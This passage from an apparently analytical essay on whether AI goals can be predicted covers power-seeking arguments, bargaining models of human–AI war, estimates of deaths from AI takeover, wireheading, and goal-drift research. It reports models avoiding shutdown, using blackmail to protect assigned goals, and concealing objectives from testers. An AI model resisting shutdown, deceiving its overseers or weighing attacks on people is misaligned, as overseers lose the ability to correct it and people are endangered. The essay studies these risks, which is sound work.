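Gallow does find three biases in Sia's behavior. One is towards acts that allow more choices later, as the blue button does. Another is towards keeping her current desires. Suppose Sia will choose between soup and salad tomorrow, but could take a pill today that would make her choose soup. Without the pill, she can have whichever she now prefers. With it, she gets soup and altered desires. If the values of these three outcomes come from the same distribution, the better of the first two beats the third with probability 2/3, so she usually refuses the pill.

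The remaining bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. The value of a gamble is an average over its possible results, so it is rarely extremely high or low. When there are three or more acts, the best one often has an extreme value, which favors acts with more certain results. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the probabilities of choosing the three acts are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or acquiring resources. Becoming a billionaire would help him in many ways, but he isn't trying to become one, because the money isn't worth the time it would take. Self-improvement may even leave more to chance, since Sia, the AI he imagines, can't be sure what she will do once she is smarter.

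An option that leaves more choices for later can also carry a higher risk of death. Gallow imagines offering Sia a choice between ending the game safely and playing a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives the round, she faces the same choice again. Other things being equal, a Sia with random desires will probably play, because playing opens up more possible futures and she has no special desire to be alive in them.

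Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* defends part of the original idea, responding to Gallow and to Thorstad's earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose one option over another if the first offers every lottery the second does, plus others. If the first option extends the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it and would accept some small risk to get it.

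This definition covers survival when an AI could stay on, do nothing, and leave the world exactly as it would be if the AI were off. Staying on then keeps that outcome available and adds others. The definition also covers free information, because the AI can always ignore it.

Gallow warns that power can be useful merely by definition. If power just means the ability to pursue your ends without giving anything up, then it is useful in the same sense as free birthday candles, and that sense gives us no reason to expect superintelligent AIs to hoard candles. Tarsney gives a more substantive definition, but he accepts that one real option rarely includes all the possibilities of another. An AI that spends its budget on land can't spend the same money on computers, and we can't tell which purchase gives it more power unless we know its goals. He expects the prediction that AIs will seek power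 to work better for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

Gallow and Tarsney disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Almost any agent would want survival and resources if it could have them without giving anything up or ruling out other options, but whether it would make sacrifices for them depends on its goal.

### Goals that weaken the prediction

Nathaniel Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that a reason to do something is always a reason to do it rather than something else. For example, almost whatever Brett wants, he has a reason to eat people rather than poison, but this should alarm his neighbors only if those are his only two options.

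Similarly, nearly any goal gives an AI a reason to acquire extreme resources rather than none. To show that the AI is dangerous, we would need to show that its goal gives it a reason to acquire extreme resources rather than moderate ones, and many goals don't. For example, if Sharadin wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now, a million dollars is no more useful than one.

Bostrom had an answer to at least some cases like this. An AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then use more resources to check the count again and again. Each check would be worth less than the one before, but if checking had no downside and the AI had nothing better to do, it would never stop.

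Even a small penalty for using resources changes this. Suppose the AI is 99.9% sure that it has succeeded, and another check would make it 99.99% sure. If success is worth 1, the check is worth about 0.0009. An AI that also subtracted 0.001 for each check would stop checking. A goal that is easy to satisfy is therefore much less worrying if the AI also cares about the resources it uses.

Goals with short deadlines weaken the prediction too. Gallow points out that if Sia wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, conquering the world first would delay the delivery. Impatience can have the same effect without a deadline. Suppose an AI can make 100 paperclips this year, or spend the year building a factory and make 200 next year. If it values next year's paperclips at 90% of this year's, the factory is worth 180 of this year's paperclips, so the AI builds it. If it values them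 at 40%, the factory is worth only 80, so the AI makes paperclips now.

Principles can also stop an AI from using a means that would help it. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post on the blog of Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems project, summarizes Omohundro's argument as the view that for such systems the goal will always justify the means. That is true of a system whose utility function contains only the goal, but an AI with Thorstad's scruples about robbing banks would seek money in other ways or do without it. Principles rarely remove the need for means altogether, though. A humane AI running a hospital would still want electricity, and would have good reason to object if someone tried to switch it off during an operation.

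Some goals would lead an AI to do the opposite of what is predicted. The LessWrong Wiki mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible and another whose goal is to be as unintelligent as possible. Developers seem unlikely to want such goals, but a milder dislike of waste could be useful.

### What the behavior reveals

Carla predicted that next year's AGI would try to get more computing power. Her prediction is reasonable if the AGI has long-term goals that more computing power would serve, and if it can get that power easily and without breaking any of its principles. She can make this prediction without knowing whether the AGI wants to cure malaria or make paperclips.

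For the same reason, she learns little about its values if her prediction is right. Suppose 95% of humane AIs and 95% of paperclip maximizers would accept free computing power. If she thought the AGI had a 60% chance of being humane before it accepted, she should still think so afterwards. The more reliably different goals lead to the same behavior, the less she can infer about the goal from that behavior.

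A refusal could be more informative. If 40% of humane AIs but only 5% of paperclip maximizers would turn the offer down, a refusal would raise the chance that the AGI was humane from 60% to about 92%, assuming those were the only two possibilities. But a paperclip maximizer that knew we reasoned this way would also have an instrumental reason to refuse.

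## Whether an AI with pacifist values would behave peacefully

The orthogonality thesis allows for both a superintelligence that opposes violence and one that enjoys it. Even if we learned that an AI was a pacifist, we might not be able to predict how it would behave, because people use the word for several different sets of values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pacifism* describes a range from rejecting violence in everything one does to opposing only war. Some pacifists withhold taxes that would pay for armies, and some extend nonviolence to animals, so a pacifist AI might be no threat to anyone or might try to close every slaughterhouse.

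### Three ways to be peaceful

Suppose two militias are about to fight a war that would kill 10,000 people. An AI could prevent it by bombing both headquarters, which would kill 50.

An AI that wants as little violence as possible would bomb a headquarters if that prevented more violence than it caused. Rawling's *Deontology* describes the same reasoning in human ethics. If people should minimize the killing of innocents, someone may have to kill one innocent person when that is the only way to prevent more killings by others. The AI might go much further, disarming everyone and watching them constantly, or preventing anyone from having children because there would be no wars without people. Armies use the word "pacification" for suppressing violence by killing or disabling an enemy.

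An "abstainer," an AI with a rule against committing violence itself, would not drop the bombs, even to save 10,000 people. Some human pacifists accept the same consequence. The philosopher Michael Allen Fox, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, holds that even military action to protect people from severe human rights abuses is unjustified. An abstainer could still try to get the militias to negotiate, but its rule wouldn't require it to. The rule also wouldn't stop it from doing nonviolent harm, such as buying up a country's farmland and leaving the tenants with nowhere to go.

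A third AI, a bargainer, has no objection to violence but stays out of wars because it would lose more than it gained. It would bomb the militias if they threatened something it needed and bombing were the way to protect it with the least loss. Most pacifists would deny that this is real peace, because the hostile intent remains, as it did between the armed powers of the Cold War. But a forecaster can predict a bargainer's behavior without knowing its final goal, as long as it is clear what the AI would gain and lose by fighting.

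In a quiet year, nobody could tell these three AIs apart.

### When peace pays

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein asks how long a bargainer would stay peaceful. He considers AIs whose goals conflict with ours and whose power roughly equals that of human states. Such a conflict needn't end in war, and most conflicts don't, because war destroys things the two sides could have shared.

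His analysis uses the bargaining model of war, a standard tool in the study of international relations. In a simple example, an AI and humanity dispute resources worth 100. If they fight, the winner takes everything, and the AI has a 0.6 probability of winning. Each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won.

AI's expected gain from war: 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50

Humanity's expected gain from war: 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30

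If a war is worth 50 to the AI and 30 to humans, and a deal would divide 100 between them, both sides prefer any deal that gives the AI between 50 and 70. Even a paperclip maximizer that cared nothing about bloodshed would rather take 60 than fight, because it could expect to make more paperclips.

The deal can fail if the two sides disagree about who would win. If the AI thinks its chance is 0.85, it expects 75 from war and demands at least that much. Humans who put its chance at 0.6 will concede no more than 70, so no deal is acceptable to both. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between humans and AIs, because they have no past wars to learn from and nobody knows how to convert an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into its chance of victory. Many people may also assume that an AI could only be a docile servant, and both sides have a reason to bluff. But uncertainty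 alone wouldn't cause a war. If each side underestimated its own chances, there would be more deals that both preferred to fighting.

Two sides that agree on their odds of winning may still go to war if those odds are about to change. Suppose the AI is improving quickly, and its chance of winning will rise from 0.6 to 0.95. It will then expect 85 out of 100 from war and demand at least that much, leaving humans with 15 at most. Humans expect 30 from fighting now. The AI can promise to keep to today's split, but it will have a reason to break that promise once it is stronger, so humans may attack while they still have a good chance. The AI can foresee this and attack first. Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor as one example of an attack meant to stop a rival from growing stronger.

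The AI could try to win humanity's trust by paying in advance. Whether this works depends on how much of the future is at stake. If the 100 is a yearly income and a war now would decide who gets it for the next ten years, humans can expect

0.4 × 1,000 − 10 = 390

from fighting now. If they wait a year, the AI will expect 0.95 × 900 − 10 = 845 from a war over the remaining 900, so humans can hope to keep only 55 of it. Even if the AI gave them the whole of the first year's 100, they would end up with 155. Over two years instead of ten, a large enough first payment could have made peace better for both sides.

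These sums simplify a great deal by assuming that each side is a single decision-maker that cares only about its average result, that the two can divide the resources however they like, and that war has a fixed cost. In Goldstein's own version, war destroys a share of the resources. If that share is a fifth, the acceptable deals give the AI between 48 and 68. In comments on the forum version of *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, one reader doubted that either side would be unified. Another thought an AI disaster might be more like a hurricane, which nobody can negotiate with. Goldstein replied to the first that the model requires only one AI, or several acting together, with enough power to compete with states.

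Some of the most important disputes would be over things that are hard to divide. For example, an AI that lets humans keep an off switch weakens its position in every later bargain. The same goes for an AI's freedom to improve itself.

A war between humans and AIs might also be hard to limit. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities because each has cities to lose. An AI might have no cities or civilians, and its data centers might be in human cities.

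The model is least informative about an AI far stronger than we are. Goldstein excludes this case because such an AI would have no more need to bargain with us than people have to bargain with ants. If an AI had a 99% chance of winning and would lose nothing by fighting, it would demand at least 99% of whatever was in dispute. We could avoid war by accepting, but we would be left with at most 1%. Rousseau compared this sort of peace to that of Ulysses's men in the cave of the Cyclops, waiting their turn to be eaten.

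Pacifist values would help in the cases where bargaining breaks down. Suppose the AI in the example dislikes violence so much that it counts fighting as a loss of 60 instead of 10. If it overestimates its chance of winning at 0.85, it still expects only 25 from war, so any deal that gives it between 25 and 70 is better for both sides. Once its chance really has risen to 0.95, it would settle for as little as 35. But humans would have to know that the AI had these values, and a hostile AI would be just as eager to convince them that it was a pacifist. A known pacifist would also be in a weak bargaining position, because humans who were certain it would never fight could offer it almost nothing.

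### Whether we would be worth keeping

A more optimistic argument is that an AI would gain so much from us that war would rarely be worth considering, even if its goals were nothing like ours. People could wipe out bees but protect them because they pollinate crops. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves wander among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away. The wolves leave the young alone because rodents are easier to catch with the monkeys around. Even when two species are a danger to each other, they often find it easier to keep apart than to fight. Swimmers, for example, avoid jellyfish rather than trying to exterminate them. Similarly, an AI that wanted rare orchids might find it cheaper to pay people to look for them than to build robots to do it.

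Optimists add that greater intelligence would make it easier for an AI to destroy us, but also easier to cooperate with us or avoid us. They conclude that we have no reason to expect catastrophe to be more common between humans and AIs than in nature. This argument has the same fault as the counting arguments, because not knowing which effect is larger doesn't make the two equal. The examples from nature also leave out the sea mink, which hunters wiped out, and pigs, which live in cramped cages because they are useful to us.

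People who doubt that an AI would trade with us often say that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, argues that this is because we can't tell ants what we want or what we would pay, not because they are weak or useless. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, or about $3 worth of sugar. For $5 a day they could probably keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean, and they could also clear pipes and chase away other insects. An AI could tell us what it wants and what it would pay, and even "go over there and we won't kill you" would be a trade worth making. But Grace accepts that ants can do many things we can't, whereas AIs may eventually be able to do everything we can.

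Economists use the law of comparative advantage to answer the worry that an AI would be better than us at everything. Under this law, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is more productive in every industry. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), gives the example of Freedonia, which makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania. Without trade, if each country wants 30 of each, Freedonia has to work 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and trades them for Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia needs only 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

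The law assumes that both countries will continue to exist. It shows that trading with Sylvania is better than ignoring it, but not that trading is better than taking its land. After cars arrived, horses could still pull carts, but their work was sometimes worth less than their hay. If people on Earth could produce goods worth 40 to an AI, and the AI could produce goods worth 100 by using Earth's sunlight itself, the AI would gain more by taking the sunlight.

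Our usefulness to the AI could therefore protect us for a time and then end. That would make the power shift more dangerous, because the AI would lose its reasons for peace just as it became more likely to win a war.

### Whether a little concern would be enough

An AI that gave our welfare no weight at all would need some other reason to spare us, such as self-interest, because even a tiny loss of resources would be a reason not to. Sparing us might mean giving up only the sunlight that reaches Earth, about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky compares asking a superintelligence for that share with asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for $77 out of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't send you the money unless he has some reason to.

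In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a little concern for humans would be enough to make an AI treat them well. They imagine an AI that has billions of preferences and spends a billionth of the universe's resources on one of them, "free people getting what they want". They don't expect an AI to pick up such a preference, and they think the result would probably be bad even if it did. The AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for ever, or decide that all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

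They also think the AI's other preferences would interfere with its pacifism. Many people who love nature would still get rid of the mosquitoes that kill children. Similarly, an AI that was fond of people might still want to change some things about us.

Ryan Greenblatt takes a more hopeful view in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He agrees that an AI with complete power and no reason to keep us alive would kill everyone, probably as a side effect of expanding its industry. But he thinks that keeping us alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and cost well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. He puts the chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to spare us at about 85%. The motive could be its own concern for us, or the hope of a reward from someone else who cared, such as aliens it might meet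 later. He gives a 20% chance that a small motive would fail, for instance because the AI was impatient or was racing against other AIs. The chance that a small motive exists and is enough is then

0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68

After adding other ways people could die, Greenblatt estimates that if AIs took over, about half of the people alive would die on average, with a 25% chance of extinction.

These numbers are guesses, and the result depends heavily on the 85% chance of at least slight concern. One commenter, who followed similar reasoning, couldn't put that chance above 10–15%. At 15%, the chance that a small motive exists and is enough falls from 68% to 12%. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), disagrees that people would die passively while factories spread around them. He thinks they would fight back, so he expects either relatively few deaths or extinction.

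The two sides are closer than their conclusions make them sound. Greenblatt counts it as a death if an AI rewires someone's mind without consent, and he accepts that an AI with very little concern for us might boil the oceans and keep us in a shelter. The two sides mainly disagree about how often slight concern would take a form that we would welcome. Yudkowsky and Soares list many terrible forms, but that doesn't show that those forms are likely, and each would also require a particular sort of AI.

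Slight concern for humans protects them much less during a takeover than afterward, as Redwood Research acknowledges in its notes. Suppose an AI values taking over at 1,000 and counts the deaths from an attack as a loss of 1. If the attack raises its chance of success by one percentage point, the expected gain is 10 and the loss is 1, so it attacks. The same AI might look after the survivors for millions of years, because that would use few of its resources.

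### Rules that outweigh any gain

An abstainer wouldn't make this calculation. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes giving AIs absolute constraints, which are rules that no amount of good can outweigh. An AI with such a constraint ranks its options by how well they respect its duties, and considers other consequences only to break ties. If its rules forbid killing, it won't kill one person, however many headaches that would cure.

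Barrington argues in part that a rule like this would restrain an AI whose values had gone wrong. An AI that concludes it should kill millions of innocent people is far more likely to be mistaken about what we want than to have found a case in which we would want it to do so. The rule would also restrain an AI that was right about what is most valuable. Such an AI might believe that replacing us with much happier beings would be an improvement, and still refuse to do it.

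A strict ban on any risk of killing would leave an AI unable to do anything, since even driving to the supermarket could kill someone. Barrington proposes rounding off the expected harm. If an AI rounds to the nearest tenth of a death, a 1% chance of killing one person counts as 0.01 deaths, which rounds to zero, so the AI may take the risk if the benefits are large enough. A one-in-a-million chance of killing a billion people counts as 1,000 deaths, so the AI treats it as a serious violation even though the chance is much smaller.

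Rounding makes the AI's behavior depend on what it knows, which can have odd results. In Barrington's example, Ronnie has an absolute duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He is pointing a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is lined up with the barrel, many people (say, 1,000) will die unless he fires. If it isn't, firing will only frighten her.

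- If Ronnie knew the chamber was loaded, he would not fire, because that would be killing.
- If he knew it was empty, he would not fire, because he would scare Amber for nothing.
- If he doesn't know, the risk to Amber rounds to zero, and firing saves ten lives on average, so he fires.

Barrington thinks this is reasonable for someone with Ronnie's duties. But it complicates forecasting, because an AI might refuse to do something that a less-informed AI with exactly the same values would do.

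Small risks can also add up. If an AI took a separate 1% risk of killing someone on 100 occasions, the chance of at least one death would be about 63%. Barrington suggests making the rounding stricter as the AI uses up its allowance.

Developers could train such an AI in two parts, a planner that looks for the plan with the best results and a checker that vetoes any plan too likely to break a rule. Barrington expects the planner to learn not to propose what the checker will reject. It might also learn to propose killings that the checker doesn't recognize as killings. Barrington accepts that AIs with absolute rules would have a motive to look for loopholes, and gives the example of an AI that is forbidden to kill people but makes their lives so miserable that they kill themselves.

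## Whether a general-purpose AI could have no terminal goal

Rules like Barrington's restrain an AI that is trying to achieve something. But an AI might not pursue anything for its own sake. People who say that an AI would have "no values" can mean at least four things:

- It answers questions without trying to bring anything about.
- Its goals depend on the situation and don't add up to a single ranking of outcomes.
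- It starts with a goal but gives it up on reflection, or satisfies it by altering its own reward signal.
- It takes on whatever goal somebody gives it and drops that goal when the job is over.

### Answers without aims

A satnav finds the quickest way to the airport but has no goal of getting anyone there. A far more capable AI could handle harder questions in the same way, such as working out how to shorten a hospital's waiting list and leaving the staff to decide whether to do it. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that such a system could do almost all the thinking of a goal-directed one. A person would still have to look at the objective, decide what it required and ask the system for that.

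In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes that general intelligence could come from a large collection of AI services instead of a single mind. The Alignment Forum's entry *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. One service might translate contracts and another find faults in boilers. Together, the services could eventually do any task people want to automate, because developing new services would itself be one of the services. Drexler expects some services to be agents but doesn't think progress depends on them.

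A translation service that has finished translating a page has no reason to resist being switched off. To predict how a collection of services would affect the world, we would mostly need to know what its users wanted. The services could still be dangerous, since someone who wanted paperclips could ask for the best way to make them.

Drexler proposed a separate system for each task, but developers didn't build AI that way. A single language model can now do both of these jobs and many others. This breadth doesn't make the model an agent, but it does make the model easy to turn into one. People often do this so that they don't have to decide on every step themselves.

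### Thermostats and maximizers

Goal-directedness comes in degrees. Grace starts with a thermostat that keeps a room at 68 degrees. A better one might also control the windows. A system at the far extreme would upgrade the house, pay for research and build a mining empire, all to keep the room at 68 degrees. This system is close to a utility maximizer, which takes every opportunity to raise its score.

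Grace uses "pseudo-agent" for anything that pushes towards a goal without maximizing a utility function. People and all other physical systems with goals are pseudo-agents, because always finding the best action would take too much computation. A weak pseudo-agent might be a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of rules, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It could keep the house tidy for years without locking the family out to prevent mess, and nothing in its rules would lead it to rewrite itself to pursue tidiness more consistently.

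A list of rules wouldn't be enough for general-purpose work. If 20 yes-or-no facts describe the robot's situation, there are 2²⁰ possible situations, or about a million. With 100 facts there are about 10³⁰, so nobody could write a rule for each. A general-purpose AI has to cope with situations its makers never considered, and its ability to find new ways of doing a job could also lead it to ways nobody wanted.

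Grace's point doesn't depend on the rules, though. An AI could make clever plans for a supermarket chain, forecasting demand and studying the chain's rivals, without ever considering manipulating everyone's brains to raise sales. Buyers might prefer such an AI, just as many employers prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who help the company in unforeseen ways. Grace still expects companies to build AIs more goal-directed than is best for society, because other people would suffer some of the harm.

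By late 2026 models were working as agents for long periods. This differs from a possible future Grace described in 2022, in which people mainly wanted systems that turned an input into an output, like the image generator DALL-E, and few wanted agents.

### Paying to go round in circles

The coherence argument is the main theoretical reason to expect capable AIs to behave like utility maximizers. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It has A, and a trader offers it three swaps:

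1. It pays a cent to swap A for C.
2. It pays a cent to swap C for B.
3. It pays a cent to swap B for A.

The agent is back where it started, but three cents poorer. After a thousand rounds it has lost $30. No utility function could describe its preferences, because A would need a higher number than B, B than C, and C than A.

Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) makes this argument with pizza toppings and extends it to other kinds of waste. In one example, a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible could spend $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child, or $10,000 on hygiene training that saves 100 people. If he buys the transplant and turns down the training, he could save more lives by moving the money. If moving money can't save any more lives, he is acting as if a life had a consistent price, even if he would be horrified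 to name one. By the same reasoning, an AI that stopped wasting what it valued would come to act as if it had a utility function.

One reply is that we learn very little about an AI from knowing that it is coherent. Yudkowsky accepts that coherence doesn't determine what an agent values. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) similarly argues that if training stops a model from violating the axioms of rational choice, its choices will be consistent even if nobody specified its utility function. Any behavior also maximizes some utility function. For example, a vending machine maximizes one that assigns 1 to dispensing a can when it receives a coin and 0 to any other response. An AI that only answers questions could be coherent in this sense without having anything we would normally call a goal.

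The pressure to become coherent may also be weak. A company board that votes by majority can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even if each director's preferences are consistent, yet rivals rarely manage to make money from the board's inconsistency. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also argues that maximizing expected utility can have considerable drawbacks and only limited benefits.

An AI that tries to become coherent might not succeed. Grace imagines one that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a conflict and decides to value oranges and pears equally. But it still prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples, so a trader could still take its money. Grace suspects that most repairs would work better than this, but nobody knows how quickly they would turn a real system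 into something like a maximizer.

### An egg or a wedding album

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects in *There are no coherence theorems* that an agent can avoid wasteful trades without acting as if it had a utility function. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences match those of an expected-utility maximizer if and only if they satisfy four axioms. One of these, completeness, requires that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

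Suppose you can have a Fabergé egg or your long-lost wedding album, and you don't prefer either. If you were indifferent, an extra dollar with the egg would make you choose it. If you still don't prefer either with the dollar added, you have a preferential gap, which violates completeness.

A trader could try to exploit the gap. You have the egg and a dollar, and you swap them for the album, which you don't consider worse. Then you swap the album for the egg alone, which you don't consider worse than the album. You have lost a dollar. But you could have avoided this by following a simple policy: never choose anything that you like less than an option you have already turned down. Since you gave up the egg with the dollar, you would refuse the egg without it and keep the album. Thornley argues that this policy protects an agent from every trap of this kind and never requires it to act against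 its preferences, as long as it knows which trades are coming and its strict preferences are transitive. (That means that if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z.)

That last assumption may be hard to keep. Doody argues in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* that any plausible decision theory for agents with gaps will violate either transitivity or the principle that you shouldn't disprefer an option that never does worse than the alternative. An agent with gaps also has to remember what it has turned down, or it may lose the dollar after all.

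In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends completeness as a requirement of rationality. Thornley points out that even if rational agents ought to have complete preferences, it doesn't follow that advanced AIs will have them. This seems right. The coherence argument is therefore a reason to expect an AI's preferences to become somewhat more coherent, but it doesn't prove that a capable AI must have a single fixed goal.

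Gaps could also make an AI less likely to resist being switched off. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out Thornley's proof that, under six assumptions, an agent will reliably try to stop people from pressing its off button if it prefers what it expects from continuing to run, and will try to press the button itself if it prefers what it expects after shutdown. The AI that wanted oak trees had a reason to sacrifice some of them to avoid being switched off, but it needn't sacrifice any if it has a gap between every future in which it keeps running and every future in which it doesn't. Thorstad warns that existing technical solutions to the shutdown problem make AIs considerably worse at their work.

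### Different goals in different places

An agent's preferences may depend on context. Thorstad describes a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk but drops it when told to. The dog would normally rather eat it, but perhaps not once its owner has objected. An AI's preferences could depend on context much more than the dog's. It might bargain hard for a buyer in the morning and for a seller in the afternoon. A language model can also play characters with quite different aims.

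*Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?*, a 2022 essay on the forum LessWrong, questions whether a mind needs one permanent goal that governs all its abilities. An AI that plays chess well chooses its moves by aiming to win the game, and a further goal such as making paperclips wouldn't help it choose them. It isn't obvious why the AI must also have a higher goal that it can never revise. People do general-purpose work without one. A doctor can care about patients at work and a son at home without ever deciding how to weigh the patients' interests against the son's.

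If an AI has no terminal goal, a forecaster has to know both the AI and the situation it is in. Someone could predict its behavior correctly for a year and then be wrong the first time it had to do an unfamiliar job.

### Losing the goal or faking the score

An AI could also lose its goal by learning something. Suppose its only goal is to carry out the wishes of a dead king's heirs, and it discovers that the king had no heirs. Every outcome would then have the same value for it. It might be as clever as before, but it would have no reason to choose one plan over another, or to object if someone gave it a new goal. We could predict its behavior only from its habits or its instructions. AIs like this would probably be rare, because a company whose AI stopped working would repair or replace it.

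An AI that alters its own reward signal is more dangerous. Like AIXI, an AI whose goal is a high score would have no reason to keep making paperclips once it could tamper with the counter that determines its score. Researchers call such tampering wireheading, after experiments in which rats kept pressing a lever that stimulated their brains.

The AI may then look as if it wants nothing, but it still has a terminal goal, which is the score. If it cares only about today's score, it may sit quietly. If it cares about its total over the next ten years, a 1% chance that someone will permanently repair the counter costs it

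0.01 × 3,650 = 36.5 days

of full score, so it has a strong reason to keep people away. It could do general-purpose work for as long as honest work was the best way to earn points. Anyone who had watched it only during that time would have made a bad forecast.

Reinforcement learning doesn't have to produce an AI like this. Drexler argues that the systems it trains don't, in general, seek reward. Developers use reward to adjust a system, and this can work without the system wanting reward.

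### What long tasks show

An AI that takes on any goal it is given can do general-purpose work, and today's agents seem closest to this. To predict what they will do, we would start with their instructions. But an agent that works on an assigned task for days might look just like one that wants the result for its own sake.

Early agents weren't good at sticking to their tasks. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) tracked agents through more than 100,000 tokens, or pieces of text, and every agent tended to drift further from its assigned goal under competing pressures. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated that paper's stock-trading test with newer models. They told each agent to maximize profit, then used news and messages to push it towards cutting emissions. Over 30 steps, every model except the old GPT-4o-mini kept to the profit goal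 almost perfectly.

This persistence was easy to upset. When newer models took over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted, several drifted too. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. An AI that wanted profit for its own sake would have no reason to copy a predecessor's mistakes.

Menon and colleagues also had agents pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote their instructions to make low emissions the goal. GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, as we would expect if they had pursued profit only because they were instructed to. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The standard version of Claude was more likely continuing the pattern of its own earlier trades than pursuing profit as a terminal goal, since the version that reasons before answering was good at switching.

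An assigned goal can still be dangerous while it lasts. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) discusses tests in which models used blackmail to protect a goal given in their instructions, such as serving American interests. The paper treats each case as a choice between doing harm and losing the goal. A forecaster would therefore need to know both a model's task and how the model weighs harm against it.

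Some models also kept working after a warning that they were about to be shut down. Thorstad reports a test in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a list of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. The strongest wording reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%. In a separate test, researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behavior in three leading models by adding an explanation of how to shut down to the instruction. Clearer instructions probably wouldn't have made so much difference if these models had valued survival for its own sake, unless they were hiding that they did.

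Goal-directedness can also mean how hard an AI tries. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how fully a model uses its abilities on a task:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (best score its abilities allow − random score)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give 15 centimeters on average, the model's skill at measuring blocks would allow 17, and it manages 16. Its goal-directedness is 1/2, because it achieves half of the improvement over random choice that its skill allows. A model that measures badly could still score 1 by making full use of the skill it has.

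Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025, and most scored below 1. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger job. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once before moving on. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. Newer models have since replaced all eight. The test also covered only goals given in the prompt, so it doesn't show whether a model has goals of its own. A model could even score low because it has its own goal, such as finishing quickly.

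Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, look at failures instead. They distinguish systematic bias, where a model gives the same wrong answer every time, from erratic error, where its wrong answers vary. They found that the longer models reasoned or acted, the more erratic their errors became. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect future AIs to cause something like industrial accidents more often than they steadily pursue a wrong goal. That may be too hopeful, because erratic actions can serve a steady goal, as when a thief tries a different window every night.

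Odd behavior can also suggest a goal that isn't there. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a model to cross a small maze to a goal square. The model always fetched the key when a locked door blocked the way, and it still picked up the key in 17% of runs when the door was removed and the key was useless. The model might value keys for their own sake, but more likely it had learned that keys in mazes are usually useful.

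Changing an AI's instructions would reveal a terminal goal only if the AI didn't hide it. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) warns that a model with a persistent objective of its own could conceal it throughout testing, whatever the prompt. To find a hidden goal, researchers may have to look inside the model. Arghal and colleagues looked inside their maze runner and found a rough map that included the runner's position and the goal square, but they knew what to look for because they had chosen the goal.

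## Whether training gives an AI the goals its makers intend

Design competence, the first of Bostrom's three routes to predicting an AI's motives, works only if developers can give an AI the goals they choose. Anthropic, for example, has written a constitution describing how its Claude models should act and why. But training rewards a model for what it does, and the same good behavior can come from different goals.

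The writer Benjamin Todd imagines three AIs. One always tells the truth, another tells the truth when it might get caught lying, and a third tells people what they want to hear. Training could reward all three in the same way, though Todd thinks the third would probably get the most reward.

### A mouse that ignored the cheese

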